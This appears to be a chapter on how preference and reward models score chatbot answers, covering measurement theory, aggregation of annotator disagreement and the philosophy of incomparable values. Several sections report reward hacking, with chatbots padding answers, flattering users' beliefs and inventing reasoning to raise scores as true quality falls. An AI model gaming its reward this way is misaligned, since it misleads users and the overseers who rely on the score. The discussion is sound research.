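The same methods work outside ethics. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained models to score the quality of prose. They used 1,282 paragraphs that language models had written and professional writers had edited, each with a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. They trained some models to pick the edited version from a pair, assuming that editing had improved it, and others to predict the scores directly. The two kinds of label are at least consistent with each other.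 *Can AI writing be salvaged* (2024), which introduced the data, reports that writers made an average of 10.2 edits to texts rated 2 and only 2.4 to texts rated 10.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the scorers on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets, about two fifths of them by crowdworkers and the rest by experts. The best scorer picked the preferred text 74% of the time. General-purpose models of the period, such as GPT-4o, did little better than chance, and one of them preferred an AI-written imitation to a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. The researchers also used the scorer to choose among several revisions of a draft, and nine experienced writers compared the results. The writers agreed with the scorer 66% of the time, and 72% when the scores differed by more than a point. This increase suggests that the size of the difference between scores carries some information, and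 not only their order.

How impressive 66% is depends on how often writers agree with one another. In every training pair, the worse text was unedited AI prose, so a model could also do well by learning to recognise AI prose without learning what makes writing good. To guard against this, the researchers included comparisons between two human-written texts and ran a commercial AI detector on the benchmark as a baseline.

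### What else raises the score

Shortcuts of this kind are common. If people tend to prefer longer answers because they contain more information, length predicts their choices, and a preference model can reduce its loss by rewarding length itself. The training data can correct this only if it includes enough pairs in which the longer answer is worse. Raheja and Pochhi describe "length hacking" as a problem for all current methods of learning from preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also lists agreeing with whatever the user believes and inventing reasoning as ways to raise scores without improving answers.

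Style sometimes should affect the score. Lambert thinks this stage of training is largely about style, and he contrasts a curt reply to someone panicking about a presentation with a warm and practical one. In that case, tone is part of what makes the reply good. Whether a preference for friendly phrasing is a bias depends on what the score is supposed to measure, which the comparisons don't determine. If raters were asked only "Which do you prefer?", the score combines honesty, warmth, length and layout according to how much each influenced their choices.

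### When a chatbot trains on the score

A small error in the score can do great damage once a chatbot is trained to maximise it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this by treating the score as a mixture of true quality and a spurious component. RLHF also penalises the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. The weaker the penalty, the more the chatbot concentrates on the answers with the highest scores.

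Suppose a chatbot produces good plain answers, mediocre padded ones and useless ones equally often. The score is 60% true quality and 40% padding. The table applies the paper's formula with a strong penalty (a weight of 0.2) and a weak one (0.05).

| | True quality | Padding | Score | Share before training | Share with strong penalty | Share with weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and plain | 0.8 | 0 | 0.48 | 33% | 30% | 4% |
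| Mediocre and padded | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 | 33% | 67% | 96% |
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 3% | 0% |
| Average score | | | | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Average quality | | | | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Training on the score helps at first because it removes the useless answers. Further training mostly replaces good answers with padded ones. The average score keeps rising while quality falls almost to where it started.

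In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in language models. Having people judge every stage of training would have been expensive, so they used a stronger reward model to represent true quality, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes their chart, in which the two reward models' scores drift apart as the chatbot moves further from its original behaviour, and the stronger model's score eventually falls. The experiment shows how one learned score fails by the standard of another, but it doesn't directly show how people would have judged the answers.

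*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* still finds this problem in RLHF, in direct preference optimization, and even when engineers leave the chatbot unchanged and only pick its highest-scoring answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) is a good test because its legal questions have known answers, so true quality can be measured without a second score. Early in training, between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, the model failed 141 of 320 held-out questions that it had answered correctly before training, and correctly answered only 4 that it had previously failed. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

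Such a collapse is not inevitable. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on when selecting for a flawed measure stays useful. The highest scores belong mostly to good answers if outstanding answers are more common than wildly overrated ones, and mostly to overrated ones if the reverse is true. Engineers can also compare several reward models and distrust answers on which the models disagree, or stop training when fresh human judgments of the answers get worse.

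None of this shows that a reward model isn't judging, since human judges can be fooled in similar ways. Students learn what examiners like, and a long essay full of citations may impress a tired examiner. But an examiner who notices the trick can change how she marks, whereas a fixed reward model keeps rewarding it until engineers retrain the model.

### When the annotators disagree

The training loss treats all comparisons as if one person had made them. Dong and colleagues, citing earlier work by Siththaranjan and others, note that the resulting scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count. This voting method scores each candidate by the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins, added up over all voters and all other candidates.

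Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a short answer to a detailed one, and the detailed one to the same text with typing errors. The other 40% like the detailed answer best and prefer even the version with errors to the short answer. The short answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, for a total of 1.2. The detailed answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the short one and 100% with the version containing errors, for a total of 1.4. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the preference model therefore gives the detailed answer the higher score and predicts that 58% of people prefer it to the short one, although only 40% do.

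If engineers removed the misspelt version from the data, the short answer would score higher than the detailed one, so the order of two answers can depend on what else is in the dataset. One could defend ranking the detailed answer higher because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank the short one last. But that is an argument about fairness between groups, and someone who only collected comparisons and minimised the loss has not considered it.

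A larger or better model does not remove the difficulty. Dong and colleagues prove that a preference model's error has two sources. First, the model may fail to distinguish answers that people distinguish, and a richer internal representation reduces this error. Second, pooled comparisons may not fit any single score, sometimes because they form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A richer representation exposes more of these conflicts. In their experiments on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, a representation of intermediate size often had the smallest total error.

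Engineers also cannot always recover the disagreement afterwards. A 60% preference for one answer may mean that everyone leans slightly towards it or that two groups firmly disagree. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that engineers cannot identify the types of annotator from comparisons between pairs, and need rankings of three or more answers.

### Are preferences values?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even if all these problems were solved and a model predicted everyone's preferences perfectly, it would not have captured what people value. A preference only ranks one option above another, so it is thin in the sense used earlier. People form preferences for reasons, and many of those reasons involve thick concepts such as helpfulness, beauty or health.

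Two people may both prefer an honest condolence letter to a warm one, one person because it is honest and the other because it is short. The comparison records the same preference for both, but they will choose differently between a long honest letter and a short evasive one. More comparisons would help to separate honesty from brevity, but no finite set can separate every pair of reasons that might lead to different choices in some future case. Someone who knew each person's reason could predict both choices without more comparisons.

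One reply is that a preference model can represent honesty and brevity internally and learn a weight for each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much in favour of this approach but think it oversimplifies. To decide whether a research paper is novel, you have to compare it with what the field already knows, and to decide whether an act is helpful, you have to work out what the other person was trying to do. In their own account, people evaluate options under several concepts, combine the results as far as they can, and then decide. This resembles the claim that machines judge by detecting attributes and applying weights, except that the combining step may leave some options unranked. They object to treating bare preferences as the whole of value, but not to the idea that machines can learn values, and they allow that language models may learn roughly what many evaluative words mean from human text.

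According to The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024), Chang objects that machine learning pursues "evaluative ends through non-evaluative criteria", and she compared the results to King Midas's wish. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, gives her example of hiring. An employer wants someone productive and reliable, but the software looks for applicants whose CVs resemble those of successful employees. In *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, she warns that such systems misrepresent human values by approximating them with "surface-level data points".

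The objection fits the CV software well, but it fits a preference model less clearly, because annotators who say which letter is kinder are making an evaluative judgment, and the model learns from that judgment. The model has only the text to go on, but so does a human reader, so whether the objection applies depends on what the model extracts from the text. A model that rewards length and jargon is using a non-evaluative proxy, as Chang says. Her examples do not show whether every model must do so, which depends on how machines can learn evaluative concepts.

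A defender of preference models can also accept that preferences are not values. A careful reader's choice can be evidence that one letter is better without being what makes it better, just as a thermometer reading is good evidence of a temperature without being the temperature. Engineers already rely on this distinction when they worry that training on a score reduces true quality. That worry would make no sense if the score were the value, because an answer with a higher score could not then be worse.

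The defence requires evidence from people who are in a position to know. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, and the designers can then overrule them at will. They may provide evidence, either about the matter itself or about what their community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide, as a representative group of citizens might. Coyne points out that each role calls for different people and different questions. Evidence about whether an answer is true should come from people with relevant knowledge, whereas authority requires a representative sample, and disagreement within that sample should not be averaged away as error. Designers often mix the roles without saying which they intend, and then nobody can tell whether a score estimates how good an answer is, how popular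 it is, or what a group has decided.

Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions and choosing the right role for each. For the letter to the grieving friend, doctors could judge whether an earlier trip to the hospital would have saved the father, and people who have lost a parent could judge which wording is kind. It is harder to choose a role for deciding how much honesty to give up for kindness. If there is a correct answer, some people may know it better than others. If there isn't, people can still agree on a weight, but a model trained on their choices will have learned what they decided rather than an estimate of a correct answer.

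## When can different qualities be put on one scale?

Asking how much honesty to give up for kindness makes sense only if one can weigh the two against each other. Some critics think that assigning a number to either is already a mistake. In their view, numbers describe quantities, and honesty and kindness are qualities.

Mineral hardness is a quality too, and the ordinal Mohs scale ranks it only by which minerals scratch which others. Later methods, such as Brinell's and Vickers's, put hardness on a ratio scale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. These methods press a hard object into the material, so they may not measure the same quality. Either way, the Mohs scale used numbers legitimately before anyone had a unit of hardness.

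### From comparisons to numbers

Suppose someone compares condolence letters, and her comparisons are complete and transitive. Complete means that of any two letters, at least one is at least as good as the other. (If each is at least as good as the other, they are equally good.) Transitive means that if one letter is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes call an ordering with both properties a weak order.

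These conditions guarantee that numbers can represent the ranking of any finite pile of letters. Each letter's score can be the number of letters it is at least as good as, counting itself. If two of four letters tie for best and the other two don't tie, the scores are 4, 4, 2 and 1.

The scores match the ranking for any two letters, P and Q. If P is at least as good as Q, then by transitivity P is at least as good as every letter that Q is at least as good as, so P's score is at least as high as Q's. If P is not at least as good as Q, then by completeness Q is better than P, and by transitivity Q is at least as good as every letter that P is at least as good as. Q is also at least as good as itself, while P is not at least as good as Q, so Q's score is higher.

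Comparisons must also be complete and transitive to match a set of scores, because any two numbers can be compared and their order is transitive. Someone who thinks that values do not fit a scale must therefore deny one of these conditions or expect a scale to represent more than an order. If two letters can be on a par, as Chang thinks, then comparisons between letters are not complete.

The proof requires only that people can compare whole letters, so honesty and warmth need not share a unit. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, give a similar example from physics: momentum, which depends on mass and velocity. Mass is measured in kilograms and velocity in metres per second, but a slow lorry and a fast car can both be placed on the scale of momentum.

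### How much better, and why

The scores 4, 4, 2 and 1 don't show how much better one letter is than another. If someone adds twenty letters that fall between the best two and the third, the gap in scores grows from 2 to 22, although the original letters haven't changed. The scores also don't show why a letter is good. One of the letters that scored 4 may be good because it is honest, and the other because it is warm.

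People say that one thing is "much better" than another or "twice as good", and some linguists conclude that "better" has at least an interval scale. The philosopher Erich Rast disagrees. In *Does “Better Than” Have a Common Scale?* (2024), he shows that such phrases can be defined by rank alone. For example, one item might count as much better than another if the gap between their ranks is at least 30% of the number of items. Of seven items, the best is then much better than the fifth (a gap of 4/7) but not much better than the third (2/7). This definition has the odd result that inserting enough items between two nearly equal ones would make one of them "much better" than the other. Still, it shows that ordinary speech does not prove that value has a stronger scale than a ranking.

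Rast concludes that the type of scale depends on what people are comparing. Money has a true zero and a unit, but he finds no evidence that many moral comparisons give more than a ranking. Paying a debt is better than not paying it, but nobody can literally mean that it is ten times better. A reviewer objected that giving a blind person directions and helping them across the street seems twice as good as only helping them across. Rast replies that such ratios may work for acts of the same kind, but that giving a child a lollipop and preventing a murder is not twice as good as only preventing the murder.

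When outcomes are uncertain, ranking them is not enough to determine the better choice. Rast considers a choice between $800 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,000. If the value of a sum is its square root, the certain $800 is worth 28.3 and the gamble is worth 22.4 on average. Squaring the value of each sum keeps all sums in the same order, but the certain $800 is then worth 800 and the gamble 1,000, so the gamble becomes the better choice.

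### When warmth makes a letter worse

Suppose a reader thinks warmth improves an honest letter but makes an evasive one worse, because the affection looks like a way of avoiding the question. She ranks four letters in the order shown.

| Letter | Honesty | Warmth | Score by counting | Honesty + (honesty − 2) × warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and warm | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Honest and cool | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
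| Evasive and cool | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Evasive and warm | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

No weighted sum of honesty and warmth gives this order. The two honest letters differ only in warmth, as do the two evasive ones. The warmer honest letter is better, so warmth needs a positive weight, but the warmer evasive letter is worse, so warmth also needs a negative weight. Renumbering the levels of warmth does not help, because the step from 1 to 3 would still have to raise the total for an honest letter and lower it for an evasive one.

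A single score does not have this difficulty, as the last two columns show. Interaction between attributes therefore rules out one way of calculating a score, but a single score is still possible. A preference model whose last step is a weighted sum is also still possible, because that step adds up the numbers in the hidden state, and one of those numbers could track warmth used to avoid a question.

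The British philosopher G. E. Moore made this kind of interaction central to his theory of value in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He called a whole an organic unity if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. His best-known example is the awareness of a beautiful object. He thought this awareness had great value, even though awareness by itself and a beautiful object that nobody perceives each had little value.

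Moore held that a part has the same value in every whole, and that any difference in value belongs to the whole. Others, such as Jonathan Dancy, think a part's contribution can change, so that warmth in an evasive letter is no longer good at all. The formula in the table fits both views. It equals honesty + warmth + (honesty − 3) × warmth, which a follower of Moore can read as a constant value for warmth plus a penalty on the evasive letter as a whole. Both readings give the same scores, so comparing more letters could not show which is right.

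In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out when a sum does fit. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, starts from a ranking of combinations and assumes no numbers for either attribute. A sum fits only if warmth that improves a letter at one level of honesty improves it at every level, and the evasive letters violate this condition.

Another condition concerns trade-offs. Write each letter as (honesty, warmth), and suppose that a reader prefers (1, 2) to (2, 1) and (2, 3) to (3, 2). If each level of each attribute adds a fixed amount to the total, then:

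honesty 1 + warmth 2 > honesty 2 + warmth 1

honesty 2 + warmth 3 > honesty 3 + warmth 2

Adding the two lines and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves honesty 1 + warmth 3 > honesty 3 + warmth 1. She must therefore prefer the loving but evasive reply B, rated (1, 3), to the honest but cool reply A, rated (3, 1). If she prefers A, no way of numbering the levels gives sums that fit her ranking.

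Luce and Tukey also proved that if a ranking meets these conditions and some more technical ones, a sum fits it, and the ranking fixes the sizes of the steps apart from the choice of zero and unit. If the same step up in warmth exactly makes up for a fall in honesty from 3 to 2 and for a fall from 2 to 1, those two steps of honesty are equal. Comparisons of whole letters can therefore show whether a rating from 0 to 4 is more than ordinal.

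Some interactions disappear when one renumbers the levels. Momentum is the product of mass and velocity, but its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Similarly, no weights fitted MedEthEx's cases until the rating for accepting a fully autonomous decision was changed from 2 to 8. No renumbering solves the problem of an attribute that helps in some cases and harms in others. Narens and Luce describe later theories of measurement for structures that no sum fits.

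### When one value always comes first

Someone might hold that no amount of warmth makes up for any loss of honesty, and consider warmth only when two letters are equally honest. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter of a word only when the first letters match. On scales from 0 to 4, a score with a large enough weight for honesty, such as 5 × honesty + warmth, produces the same order, as with Mill's judges.

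In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no score can rank letters first by honesty and then by warmth if both attributes vary continuously. At each level of honesty, a letter with the greatest possible warmth must score higher than one with no warmth, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different levels of honesty cannot overlap, because every more honest letter must score above every less honest one. Each gap contains a fraction, so every level of honesty would have a different fraction. But a numbered list can include every fraction, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include every point on a continuous line. There are therefore too few fractions for all the levels of honesty, so no such score exists.

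Varma (1989) complains in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* that some finance textbooks asserted that comparability and transitivity are always enough for a numerical scale.

Debreu's result does not prevent a computer from scoring letters. There are finitely many texts below any given length, so the counting method works for them. Even without a limit on length, one could number all possible texts, give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and score each text by the total weight of the texts it is at least as good as. The earlier proof then applies with weights in place of counts. People can also distinguish only a limited number of degrees of honesty.

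Absolute priority causes more trouble when engineers train a chatbot on the scores, because RLHF raises the average score. Suppose a change makes every letter one step warmer but one letter in ten a step less honest. With the score 5 × honesty + warmth, the average rises by 1 for warmth and falls by 0.5 for honesty, so training pushes the chatbot towards the change. With the score 100 × honesty + warmth, the average falls by 9, so training pushes it away from the change, even though both formulas rank individual letters in the same order. To keep honesty first, engineers would have to give it a large enough weight or separately forbid any loss of honesty.

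They could not easily learn the right weight from comparisons. If every judge prefers the more honest letter, the Bradley-Terry formula fits best when the gap between the scores is infinite. Thurstone's method has the same problem. *Adapting Thurstone's Law of Comparative Judgment to fuse preference orderings* (Franceschini and Maisano, 2020) describes a simple remedy, which is to treat any majority above 97.7% as 97.7%. The gap is then finite, but its size comes from the cut-off rather than from the judges.

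### When preferences run in a circle

Transitivity can fail too. Suppose someone compares three letters by choosing whichever is better in more respects.

| Letter | Honesty | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A person might prefer X to Y for its honesty and warmth, Y to Z for its honesty and brevity, and Z to X for its warmth and brevity. On a single scale, X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X, which is impossible. Raheja and Pochhi argue that preferences form cycles like this because different attributes decide different comparisons.

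A group can produce the same cycle even if each member ranks the letters consistently. If one person cares only about honesty, another only about warmth and a third only about brevity, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A preference model trained equally on all three pairs fits them best by giving every letter the same score. It then predicts an even split on each pair, though every actual split is two to one.

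Philosophers disagree about whether goodness itself can be cyclic. According to Rast, Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued that "better than" is not always transitive, while John Broome and Jacob Nebel defend transitivity. One argument for transitivity is the money pump, in which someone with cyclic preferences among three paintings would pay to exchange the third for the second, pay again to exchange the second for the first, and pay once more to get the third back. Rast points out that if Temkin is right, "better than" does not have even an ordinal scale. However, the example of the three letters does not support Temkin. Counting the respects in which one letter is better ignores how much each respect matters, so the reader's cycle may only be the result of a bad method. The group's cycle is not anyone's judgment.

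Some researchers have dropped the single score to represent cycles. A general preference model takes in two answers and estimates how likely people are to prefer one to the other. Such a model can place each answer on a circle and predict that people will prefer it to any answer less than half a turn ahead. If X, Y and Z are evenly spaced, they form the cycle above. The Bradley-Terry formula is the special case in which the comparison depends only on the difference between two scores.

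When there is no score to maximise, a chatbot can be trained with Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed. The training aims for a mix of answers that people would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival chatbot. A chatbot that always wrote X would lose to one that always wrote Z, but one that wrote X, Y and Z a third of the time each would at least tie with any rival, like a player who chooses at random in rock, paper, scissors. In practice, Nash learning also penalises the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour, as RLHF does.

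Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, argue that preparing for the worst possible rival may be too pessimistic. Their method starts with an answer from the original chatbot and replaces it with another of that chatbot's answers, chosen at random but with a bias towards those that people prefer to the current one. Repeating this over many rounds produces a stable mix of answers. They prove that the mix settles faster the closer people's preferences are to fitting a single score. If preferences nearly fit one, the first round gives almost the same result as RLHF with each answer scored by its average advantage over the original chatbot's answers. The second round adds the main correction for cycles, and later rounds change little, so two may be enough. Data from real annotators would be needed to tell whether their preferences are that close to a single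 score.

Engineers can use these methods to decide what a chatbot should write, but the methods don't measure how good a letter is. A mix of one third each, for example, doesn't show how good X is. A general preference model can predict that people would choose X over Y, but if the preferences are cyclic, it can't consistently rank one letter as best.

### Has anyone shown that kindness comes in amounts?

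Even where a scale fits, people may read more into its numbers than anyone has established. The psychologist Joel Michell (1997) makes this criticism of his own discipline in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*. He distinguishes the scientific task of showing that an attribute is a quantity from the instrumental task of building a procedure to measure it. An attribute is a quantity only if its magnitudes add up in certain ways. Scientists can test this directly for length by checking that two rods laid end to end span the same distance in either order. The evidence for temperature is indirect. The claim that either attribute is a quantity could have turned out false, so scientists have to test it.

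Michell argues that psychologists went straight to the instrumental task. He blames Stevens, who defined measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rule" and later added that any rule would do. The British committee that debated the measurement of sensation had used Stevens's loudness scale as a test case. Stevens had built the scale by asking listeners when one tone sounded half as loud as another and taking their answers at face value. Under his definition, this procedure counted as measurement whether or not loudness was a quantity. Michell examined 44 psychology books that defined measurement. He found that 39 used a version of Stevens's definition and none gave a definition close to the one used in physics.

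Additive conjoint measurement gave psychologists a way to test the assumption, but Michell reports that few used it. Norman Cliff, a more sympathetic critic, attributed this largely to difficult mathematics, a lack of impressive results and the problem of error. Error is a problem because a reader who violates one of Luce and Tukey's conditions may simply have been tired. Luce and Suppes partly agree with Michell, observing that ability testing is not based on axioms, but they think the scientists who declared sound psychological measurement impossible in the 1940s were wrong. Michell (2020) goes further and rejects the theory that measuring consists in representing relations by numbers.

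Michell's charge applies to learned scores when engineers rely on the size of the gaps between them. When engineers use a reward model only to pick the best of several answers, just the order of the scores matters. But RLHF averages the scores, so the gaps matter too, and their size depends on the Bradley-Terry formula's assumptions about how people's choices vary.

Engineers can test that assumption against the percentages, as in the example of the three news summaries. But even a good match would not show that kindness or overall quality comes in amounts. Researchers could investigate that by writing letters that vary separately in honesty and warmth, then checking whether readers' rankings of the letters meet Luce and Tukey's conditions.

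An engineer might reply that a reward model is a tool that only has to produce better chatbots. Michell's argument is compatible with this, provided that nobody describes the score as a measurement of how good an answer is. The reply also applies to ordinary value judgments, since a person who says that one letter is kinder than another is only ranking them. If kindness has no units, a score of 3.2 is not an amount of kindness, but a model could still rank the letters correctly.

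## What if neither option is better and they are not equal?

If every letter gets a score, then for any two letters, either one scores higher or they tie. Of the two condolence letters, reply A is honest but cool, and reply B is warm but evasive. A thoughtful reader may think that neither is better, yet deny that they are equally good.

### The small-improvement argument

We can test her denial with a new version of letter A, called A+, in which the answer about the hospital is a little clearer. The reader prefers A+ to A, but when she compares A+ with B, she again finds that neither is better. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. So by her own judgments, A and B are not equally good.

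In an example from Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017), someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but it still isn't tastier than the sorbet, so the two weren't equally tasty to begin with. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, call this kind of argument the most influential current one for incommensurable options.

Giving each letter a single score cannot reproduce the reader's verdicts. If neither A nor B is better, they must have the same score. A+ must score higher than A, so it must also score higher than B, but the reader says A+ is not better than B.

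An engineer might try to save the single score by adding a margin, so that the program calls a letter better only if it leads by at least one point. With scores of −0.6 for A, 0 for B and 0.6 for A+, the program now gives all three of her verdicts. But suppose we improve B as well. Let B+ be a slightly warmer version of B, which she prefers to B but does not think better than A. The scores must satisfy this equation:

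(A+ − B) + (B+ − A) = (A+ − A) + (B+ − B)

Each improvement on the right is worth at least one point, so the two leads on the left add up to at least two. At least one of those leads must therefore be one point or more, so the program will rate A+ better than B or B+ better than A, and the reader accepts neither judgment.

### Ignorance, vagueness, incomparability or parity?

The simplest explanation of her answers is that either one letter is better or they are equal, and she doesn't know which. Comparing whole letters is complicated, and anyone's judgment has a margin of error. One clearer sentence would also not sway someone who has no idea whether A is better than B.

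Chang replies that sometimes the person choosing has nothing left to find out. If the only question is which dessert tastes better to you now, and you have tried both, nobody is in a better position to answer it than you. If the cream makes too little difference to notice, you can add more. This is good reason to think that ignorance does not explain every case. The argument is less decisive for the letters, because the reader has no special authority over what is good for a grieving friend.

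The philosopher John Broome thinks such cases are vague. In his chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange, and bluish purple is definitely not, but for some colours in between there is no definite answer. One could make "redder" precise in several ways, which philosophers call sharpenings. On Broome's account, a claim is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. "Better" would work similarly, with some sharpenings giving more weight to honesty and others to warmth.

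Broome's best argument concerns a series of choices. During the Second World War, a student of Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between staying in France with his mother, who needed him, and trying to join the Free French in Britain. Broome imagines that the student turns down a fairly safe passage one day and accepts a more dangerous one the next. Neither choice looks wrong by itself, but he ends up with the dangerous passage when he could have had the safe one. If "better" is vague, we can explain what went wrong. However we make it precise, either the safe passage was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous passage. So the student made at least one mistake, even if there is no definite answer about which choice was wrong.

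Chang raises two objections in her chapter of the same book. We can settle whether the actor Jason Statham is bald by stipulating a precise meaning for "bald", but if someone stipulates that investment banking is a better career than interior design, the question of which is better remains open. Chang also denies that the student must have made a mistake. She thinks people may rationally change direction in life, even if they end up with something worse than they could have had.

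The first objection is the harder one for Broome. A defender of vagueness could say that people keep asking which career is better because so much depends on the answer, whereas little depends on who counts as bald. Chang anticipates this reply with the example of a teacher who has to say which of two children's finger paintings is more beautiful. Hardly anything depends on the answer, but stipulating one doesn't settle the question.

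Joseph Raz, who proposed the small improvement as a test in 1986, concluded that the options in such cases are incomparable. Neither is better, they are not equal, and no other comparative relation holds between them. In his most distinctive argument, he argued that someone who would trade time with his wife for money at some rate misunderstands marriage, because refusing to make such comparisons is part of being married, as it is of being friends.

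But people do choose between such options, apparently for reasons. Raz says that when a pear and a banana cannot be compared, wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it, although the want doesn't count as a reason in comparing them. Chang replies that if the want is relevant, it should have counted in the comparison, and the pear may then be better. If it isn't relevant, she says, it cannot make the choice rational.

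Chang has another argument against incomparability, the chaining argument. It starts with a version of A so curt and muddled that it is clearly worse than B, then improves that version in many tiny steps until it becomes A. The first version is comparable with B, so if no tiny step can make comparable things incomparable, A must be comparable with B too. Andersson and Herlitz report that several philosophers doubt this argument, and it resembles the fallacious argument that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains one removes.

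Chang's own view is that the letters are on a par. She argues that people expect every comparison to come out as better, worse or equal because they think of values as quantities like weight. When two things are on a par, there is a difference in value between them, and the difference has some size, but it doesn't favour either. This happens when things differ greatly in kind but are "in the same neighbourhood" of value overall, like two essays that both deserve a B, one original and badly argued, the other careful and dull. (She uses "incommensurable" only for things that lack a common unit, which may still be easy to rank.)

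Parity is attractive mainly because it explains how people can compare such options and choose rationally between them. The reasons the options themselves provide have "run out", in Chang's phrase, but a person can commit herself to something about one option and so give herself a new reason. Someone choosing between law and philosophy might commit to intellectual excitement, and may then have most reason to become a philosopher. Or she may drift, for example by choosing law because it will please her parents, which Chang also counts as rational.

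Parity is also the most contested of these explanations, because it adds a fourth basic relation to the usual three. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz accounts for parity without treating it as basic. He defines two things as on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other.

### Goodman, Chang and Wang on machines

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, concludes from Chang's theory that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices. He argues that every machine-learning system needs an objective function, which reduces the problem to a single number. If some options are on a par, no such function can represent all human decisions. He adds that researchers cannot infer people's values from what they choose. If Alice chooses pie over sorbet, she may think that the pie is better, that the two are equally good, or that they are on a par.

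The objective function used in training can be a loss, which measures the program's errors, but the argument about objective functions treats it as a measure of how good a letter is. Engineers could train a program to give one of four verdicts on a pair of letters: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or neither is better and they are not equal. The training loss would still be a single number, but it would not rank the letters. Goodman's argument does work against programs that choose by giving each option one score, as many do.

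In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that machines making choices on people's behalf should recognise when options are on a par and then ask a human. She thinks a machine may flip a coin under uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness. When options are on a par, she thinks a coin flip is never "intrinsically" permissible, meaning that how the options compare never justifies it, though an outside reason such as saving time might.

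The philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, criticises both Goodman and Chang for not looking closely enough at how the technology works. His own argument is about optimisers, which are programs that choose whatever is best by some measure. Optimisers handle several objectives in one of two ways.

Planning software for self-driving cars uses a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and energy use to give each possible path a single score, then picks the path with the best score. A weighted sum assumes that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equal, so the software cannot classify any two paths as incommensurable.

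The other is to look for the Pareto front, which contains every option that no alternative beats in one respect without being worse in another. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies on how far a donated liver should travel, discarded those outside the front, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Wang points out that the front cannot identify incommensurable options either. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on it, because eating the cake is better in one respect, but the choice between them is not hard. The front also cannot distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones. A shopper may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, or may find them incommensurable, and both bundles are on the front in either case.

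Wang also rejects identifying incommensurable options by how evenly a program divides its probability between them, because an even split could instead mean that the options are equal or that the program is uncertain.

He sees practical consequences for training on human choices. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference only while deliberating. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases. A preference model has the same problem when annotators must always pick one of two answers. Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" button would help, because few people reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. But annotators wouldn't need to know the concept if engineers let them answer "neither is better" and then asked about a slightly improved version of one answer,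 as in the small-improvement test. This would distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones, but not from cases where the annotator is uncertain.

### Several scales instead of one

Wang himself suggests a remedy in which a program contains several scoring formulas with slightly different weights and states a preference only when all of them agree. He takes the idea from Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person torn between options to a jury whose members each hold one of the permissible rankings. Wang does not test the proposal, but the condolence letters show how it would work.

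Suppose the weight on honesty may be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and warmth gets the rest. A and B keep their ratings, and A+ gets 3.2 for honesty and 1 for warmth.

| Weight on honesty | A = (3, 1) | A+ = (3.2, 1) | B = (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.60 | 1.66 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 2.40 | 2.54 | 1.60 |

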